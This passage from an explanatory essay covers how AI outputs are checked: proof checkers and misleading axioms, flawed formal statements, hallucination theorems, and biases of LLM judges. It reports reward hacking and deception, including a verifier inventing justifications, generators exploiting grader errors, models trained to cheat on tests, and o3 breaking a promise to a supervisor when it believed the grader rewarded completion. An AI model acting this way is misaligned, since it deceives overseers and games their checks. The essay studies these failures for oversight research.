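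Running a second checker with different code makes this harder. According to NDTV, Anthropic's instructions for its VP ≠ VNP proof include a check with a separate program called nanoda. Root.cz reports that the proof passed three independently written checkers. All three would still accept a false conclusion if it followed correctly from a false assumption.

People can add assumptions to a Lean proof by declaring them as *axioms*, which the kernel accepts without proof. Mintpath presents its online repository *p-neq-np-lean* as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP. The repository declares two axioms, which Mintpath describes as classical results with published proofs. The problem is still open, so a reader should first check whether those axioms state the classical results correctly and whether the final theorem means P ≠ NP. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, but a person has to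 judge whether they are true.

### Specifications that miss what was meant

The checker can also correctly accept a proof of a statement that isn't the one people intended. Suppose someone writes the specification of `Find` but forgets the clause that no entry before the returned position i may be x. A program that always returns the length of the list then meets the specification, because the clause about the entry at i applies only when i is less than the length. The generator can supply a valid proof of this, and every checker will accept it.

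A similar mistake happened with the Navier–Stokes problem. LeanDojo, a project that applies AI to theorem proving, had published a formal version of the question, which is roughly whether smooth solutions last forever or can break down. In January 2026, members of Lean's online forum examined it in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, a discussion that Freeman started. Tomas Skrivan noticed two errors:

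- The formal version recorded how long a solution lasts as an ordinary number, but defined "lasts forever" to mean that this number equals infinity. No ordinary number does, so no solution could last forever.
- It defined a breakdown as a solution that no other solution outlasts. But it also let people choose the region where the equations had to hold, including an empty region. The equations hold automatically in an empty region, because there are no points to check. Anyone could therefore take a solution, empty its region and make it last one unit of time longer, so no solution could be the longest.

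Mirek Olšák turned both observations into Lean proofs a few lines long, and jokingly presented the result as a full solution to the problem. In this version, "lasts forever" and "breaks down" were both impossible, though Olšák pointed out that one would expect them to be opposites. The author had apparently set the whole space as the default region and assumed that nobody could change it. Skrivan worried that an AI system might find such a trick and hide it in the middle of a long and impressive proof.

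A certificate greatly reduces how much people have to read, but they must still read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is one line about whole numbers and their powers. Nobody needs to read the other 13 million lines to know what the model proved. The Navier–Stokes statement, however, depends on definitions of solutions, regions and smoothness, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

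Proving simple facts about the specification itself can catch some of these mistakes. For `Find`, one can prove from all three clauses that every list and every x have exactly one acceptable answer. Without the last clause, the proof fails on any list that contains x, because both the position of x and the length of the list are acceptable. But this proof would not catch the mistake if the customer had wanted the last occurrence of x instead of the first.

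In the forum discussion, the Lean researcher Jason Rute expected experts to examine any proof of a famous problem closely enough to find such errors. He worried more about the many smaller theorems that will never get that much attention.

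## Do learned graders fail for the reasons the theorems give?

Most of what language models write comes with no certificate that a small program could check. No proof kernel can decide whether a medical answer is clear or whether an argument in plain English has a gap, so developers often use another language model, called a *judge*, as the grader. Judges make many mistakes. Several papers use diagonal arguments to prove that every language model must make some, but the mistakes measured in experiments have more ordinary causes.

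### Theorems about hallucination

A language model *hallucinates* when it presents something false as true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make this precise by assuming a *truth function*, which gives the single correct answer to each question, and counting any other answer as a hallucination. They treat a model as a program that always finishes, and consider any list of models that a program can generate, such as all programs with a built-in polynomial time limit. They prove that for every such list, there is a computable truth function on which each model in the list gives at least one wrong answer.

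The list includes each model at every stage of its training. Call its entries h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and number all possible questions s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then choose f so that

$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i) \quad\text{for every } i$$

For example, f(sᵢ) could be the text that comes after hᵢ's answer in some fixed ordering of all texts, so model hᵢ is wrong about question sᵢ. A program can compute f by listing the models up to hᵢ, running hᵢ on sᵢ and changing the answer. This construction changes each answer on the diagonal of a table with a row for each model and a column for each question.

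If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, every model makes infinitely many errors. For example, h₅ is wrong about s₅ and every later question.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that choose their answers at random. Its truth function accepts every answer to sᵢ except the one that hᵢ is most likely to give. If there are N possible answers, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/N, so the theorem guarantees only that the model errs with at least that probability. For answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, 1/N is about 1 in 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

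*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 2024 theorem with a new proof that each model makes infinitely many errors. This proof is wrong. On question k, it contradicts the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. The proof also assumes that a program can list all computable models because there are only countably many. No program can do this if every model must finish on every input, because adding 1 to model x's output on input x would then give a computable function missing from the list. The 2024 proof avoids both mistakes.

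### A truth function chosen to contradict the models

Suppose h₃ is a program that multiplies whole numbers correctly, and s₃ is "What is 17 × 24?" The program answers 408, so f must give a different answer, such as 409. The answer 408 is then a hallucination by the theorem's definition.

The theorem therefore rules out a model that is right under every possible truth function, but not one that is right about multiplication or any other computable truth function that we fix in advance. Since f is computable, some program outside the list matches f on every question. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs a truth function from outside the list.

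The proofs of the hallucination theorems differ from the argument about program d, which runs its grader and does the opposite of the verdict. In that argument, the standard is fixed, for example as the specification of `Find`, and someone writes a program that the grader misjudges. The hallucination proofs instead fix the questions and construct a standard that the models fail. Any grader that answers yes or no fails the standard that reverses all its verdicts, but nobody wants a grader to meet that standard.

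Mohsin and colleagues add that a second model can't eliminate hallucinations by correcting the first, because the theorem applies to the correcting model too. Xu and colleagues conclude the same about models that check their own answers and about groups of models. Both papers are right because a model and its corrector together form one program, and some truth function contradicts that program. But that truth function may be unrelated to the facts. The theorem doesn't rule out a corrector that removes nine out of ten real errors, which would be very useful.

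Xu and colleagues exempt models that use outside help such as databases, because their theorem covers only models that learn from examples of questions and answers. Shi and colleagues prove that a model can avoid all hallucination by consulting a source that is always right. The model would only need to copy the source's answers, but a real search engine sometimes returns false statements.

Both 2025 papers also prove a theorem about a question with a fixed answer, whether a program finishes. Any model that must answer yes or no for every program is wrong about infinitely many of them. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This limits judges of arbitrary code, but a judge can avoid the limit by answering "I don't know" when unsure.

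### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) replied that an infinite set of errors can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask about the number 1 with probability 1/2, the number 2 with probability 1/4, the number 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong about every number above 20 and right about the rest makes infinitely many errors, but each question has only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of getting a wrong answer.

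One training method can provably make hallucinations as rare as we like, for any truth function and any distribution of user questions. The model memorises its training examples, returning the stored answer if a question appeared in training and an empty text otherwise. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough examples the model will have stored an answer to nearly every question users ask.

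Nobody could train a useful model this way, because even a 26-letter alphabet gives about 2 × 10²⁸ texts of 20 letters. Suzuki and colleagues show that without further assumptions about language or truth, every other method needs almost as much data in the worst case. Their result shows that the diagonal theorems don't prevent a real model from being made reliable, though it doesn't show how to do it. They conclude that when hallucinations cause practical problems, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

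The guarantee also requires that the examples be correct and that users ask the same kinds of questions as in training. The second condition often fails for graders, because a grader's questions are the generator's outputs, and training the generator changes those outputs. An error that affects one output in a million at the start of training may affect many more by the end.

### Ordinary error and self-preference

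A judge may be wrong simply because the question is hard. Many studies have looked for a more specific fault called *self-preference*, in which a judge rates its own model's outputs too highly.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 models, each of which produced outputs and judged the outputs of all 12. In one experiment, the models wrote programs for 177 problems, and the judges predicted whether each program would pass each of 5,685 private tests. The researchers ran the tests to get the correct answers. Among the failed tests, they compared how often each judge wrongly predicted a pass for its own programs and for those of unrelated models.

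GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the program was its own. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Qwen 235B showed no clear bias. On a simpler benchmark with criteria such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

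A strong model's few failures may also be unusually hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all the judges were right about them, GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three of the four groups and fell to 0 in the easiest group. But they did not match the failures problem by problem.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, did use matched questions. They repeated four earlier self-preference experiments in which judges chose between two answers. When a judge's own answer was the worse one, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. In a test of general helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own worse answers about 39% of the time, only 7 percentage points more often than for the replacements. For Gemma 2 9B the difference was 23 points.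 Overall, about half the earlier findings lost statistical significance, and much of what looked like self-preference was ordinary uncertainty about hard questions.

Labels alone can bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so writing style could not reveal which model had made each selection. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. Developers can easily remove these labels.

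It is less clear whether longer reasoning helps. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that judges show less harmful self-preference when they reason at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter comparison, found only limited evidence for this.

### Blind spots that generator and grader share

A judge can favour its own model's mistakes without recognising who made them. For example, a model might misread the specification of `Find` and write a program that returns the last position of x. If it misreads the specification the same way when judging, it will approve the program. This could explain part of GPT-5's high ratio, although the experiment didn't test it.

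Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong about a multiple-choice question. They did so more often if both were accurate overall or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

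Shared errors make a panel of judges less useful than it appears. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they are all wrong about the same outputs, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time, and every wrong verdict is unanimous.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. The 2025 result about developers concerned models answering questions, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a different kind of judge. Shared training could explain this, as could unstated conventions in the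 marking scheme or disagreement among the human raters who set the standard, but the data could not separate these explanations.

### A model that learns to check its own proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which Lean's kernel cannot check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained it together with a verifier that lists a proof's faults and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, when they asked the model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

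The verifier also had a flaw. It was rewarded for matching human experts' scores, so it could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues trained another grader to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real. Adding this check to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the new grader was also used to measure this improvement, so the figure may be too high.

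They then rewarded the generator for judging itself accurately. The proof counted for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. If a proof deserved a score of 0, the generator earned nothing by calling it perfect but up to 0.24 by describing its faults accurately.

Human experts marked the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The problems it fully solved were those whose proofs passed all 64 of its own checks. The hallucination theorems imply that some truth function contradicts this model's verdicts, but its self-checking still improved its proofs by mathematicians' standards.

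### Training that finds the grader's errors

Most of the answers a very accurate grader accepts can be wrong if correct answers are rare. Suppose a generator solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. Out of 10,000 attempts, the grader will accept one correct answer and about ten wrong ones. Training the generator on the accepted answers makes it produce more of the kind of wrong answer the grader accepts, so the grader accepts even more of them in the next round.

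This process and program d both find errors in a grader. Program d has to run the grader on d's own source code, but a generator in training needs only the grader's scores. It doesn't have to be able to run the grader, and its outputs don't have to refer to themselves or to the verdict.

Training can exploit a grader only if the generator can produce outputs that the grader misjudges. The exact grader for polynomial programs makes no errors, so training with it can reward only correct programs. We can explain why training exploits a faulty grader without an impossibility theorem, and no such theorem implies that a learned grader must make errors that the generator will find.

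No repair protects a grader from a new version of d, but repairing a learned grader can leave fewer errors for training to find. Shao and colleagues retrained their verifier as the generator improved, using new proofs whose faults were hard to detect. This can reduce the number of faults the verifier misses, but it doesn't guarantee that the verifier will catch them all.

#### Models that follow the grader

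A generator can drift towards a grader's errors without representing the grader. It may also learn to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper studies OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of a training run that included no safety training.

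A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then used the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

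They did this with three matters of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This required 36 retrained copies for each stage. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, copies from later stages followed the grader more than copies from earlier stages. This trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little from stage to stage.

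In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only with that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
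|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any invented documents. Its behavior changed greatly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, and might not last if it thought nobody was grading it.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please one known authority. The method nearly always identified that authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one of these, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In a weaker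 example, it rose from 2 points to 15.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains that cheating and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model that cheats may have learned one narrow trick without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. The study's main results come from a model without safety training, mostly on coding tasks, so they don't show how often released models side with a grader in ordinary use.

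### What makes learned graders more reliable

Adding judges helps most when they are accurate and make different mistakes. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference without removing it, and including good judges mattered more than including many model families. A program that runs the code, or a person with relevant expertise, is more likely to catch an error that all the language models share.

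Developers can also keep some tests out of training. Suppose the training tests run `Find` only on lists of up to a thousand entries, while the hidden tests include longer ones. The version that works only up to a thousand entries gets full marks in training but fails the hidden tests. Training responds only to errors that affect the reward, so keeping some tests out of the reward limits what training can exploit. This protection weakens if developers repeatedly choose between models by their hidden-test scores, because that is also a search for outputs that pass.

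Allowing a grader to abstain keeps doubtful verdicts out of training. Shao and colleagues discarded a proof or sent it to experts when their automatic checks could neither confirm nor rule out a fault. Pombal and colleagues found that dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference, but this method can't catch a mistake that every judge makes.

Grading is often easier when the grader checks individual steps. Shao and colleagues found it easier for a model to confirm a reported fault than to find one in a whole proof. Debate and formal certificates rely on the same idea. In a long answer that mixes calculation with opinion, a program can check the calculations, so the learned grader only has to judge the rest.
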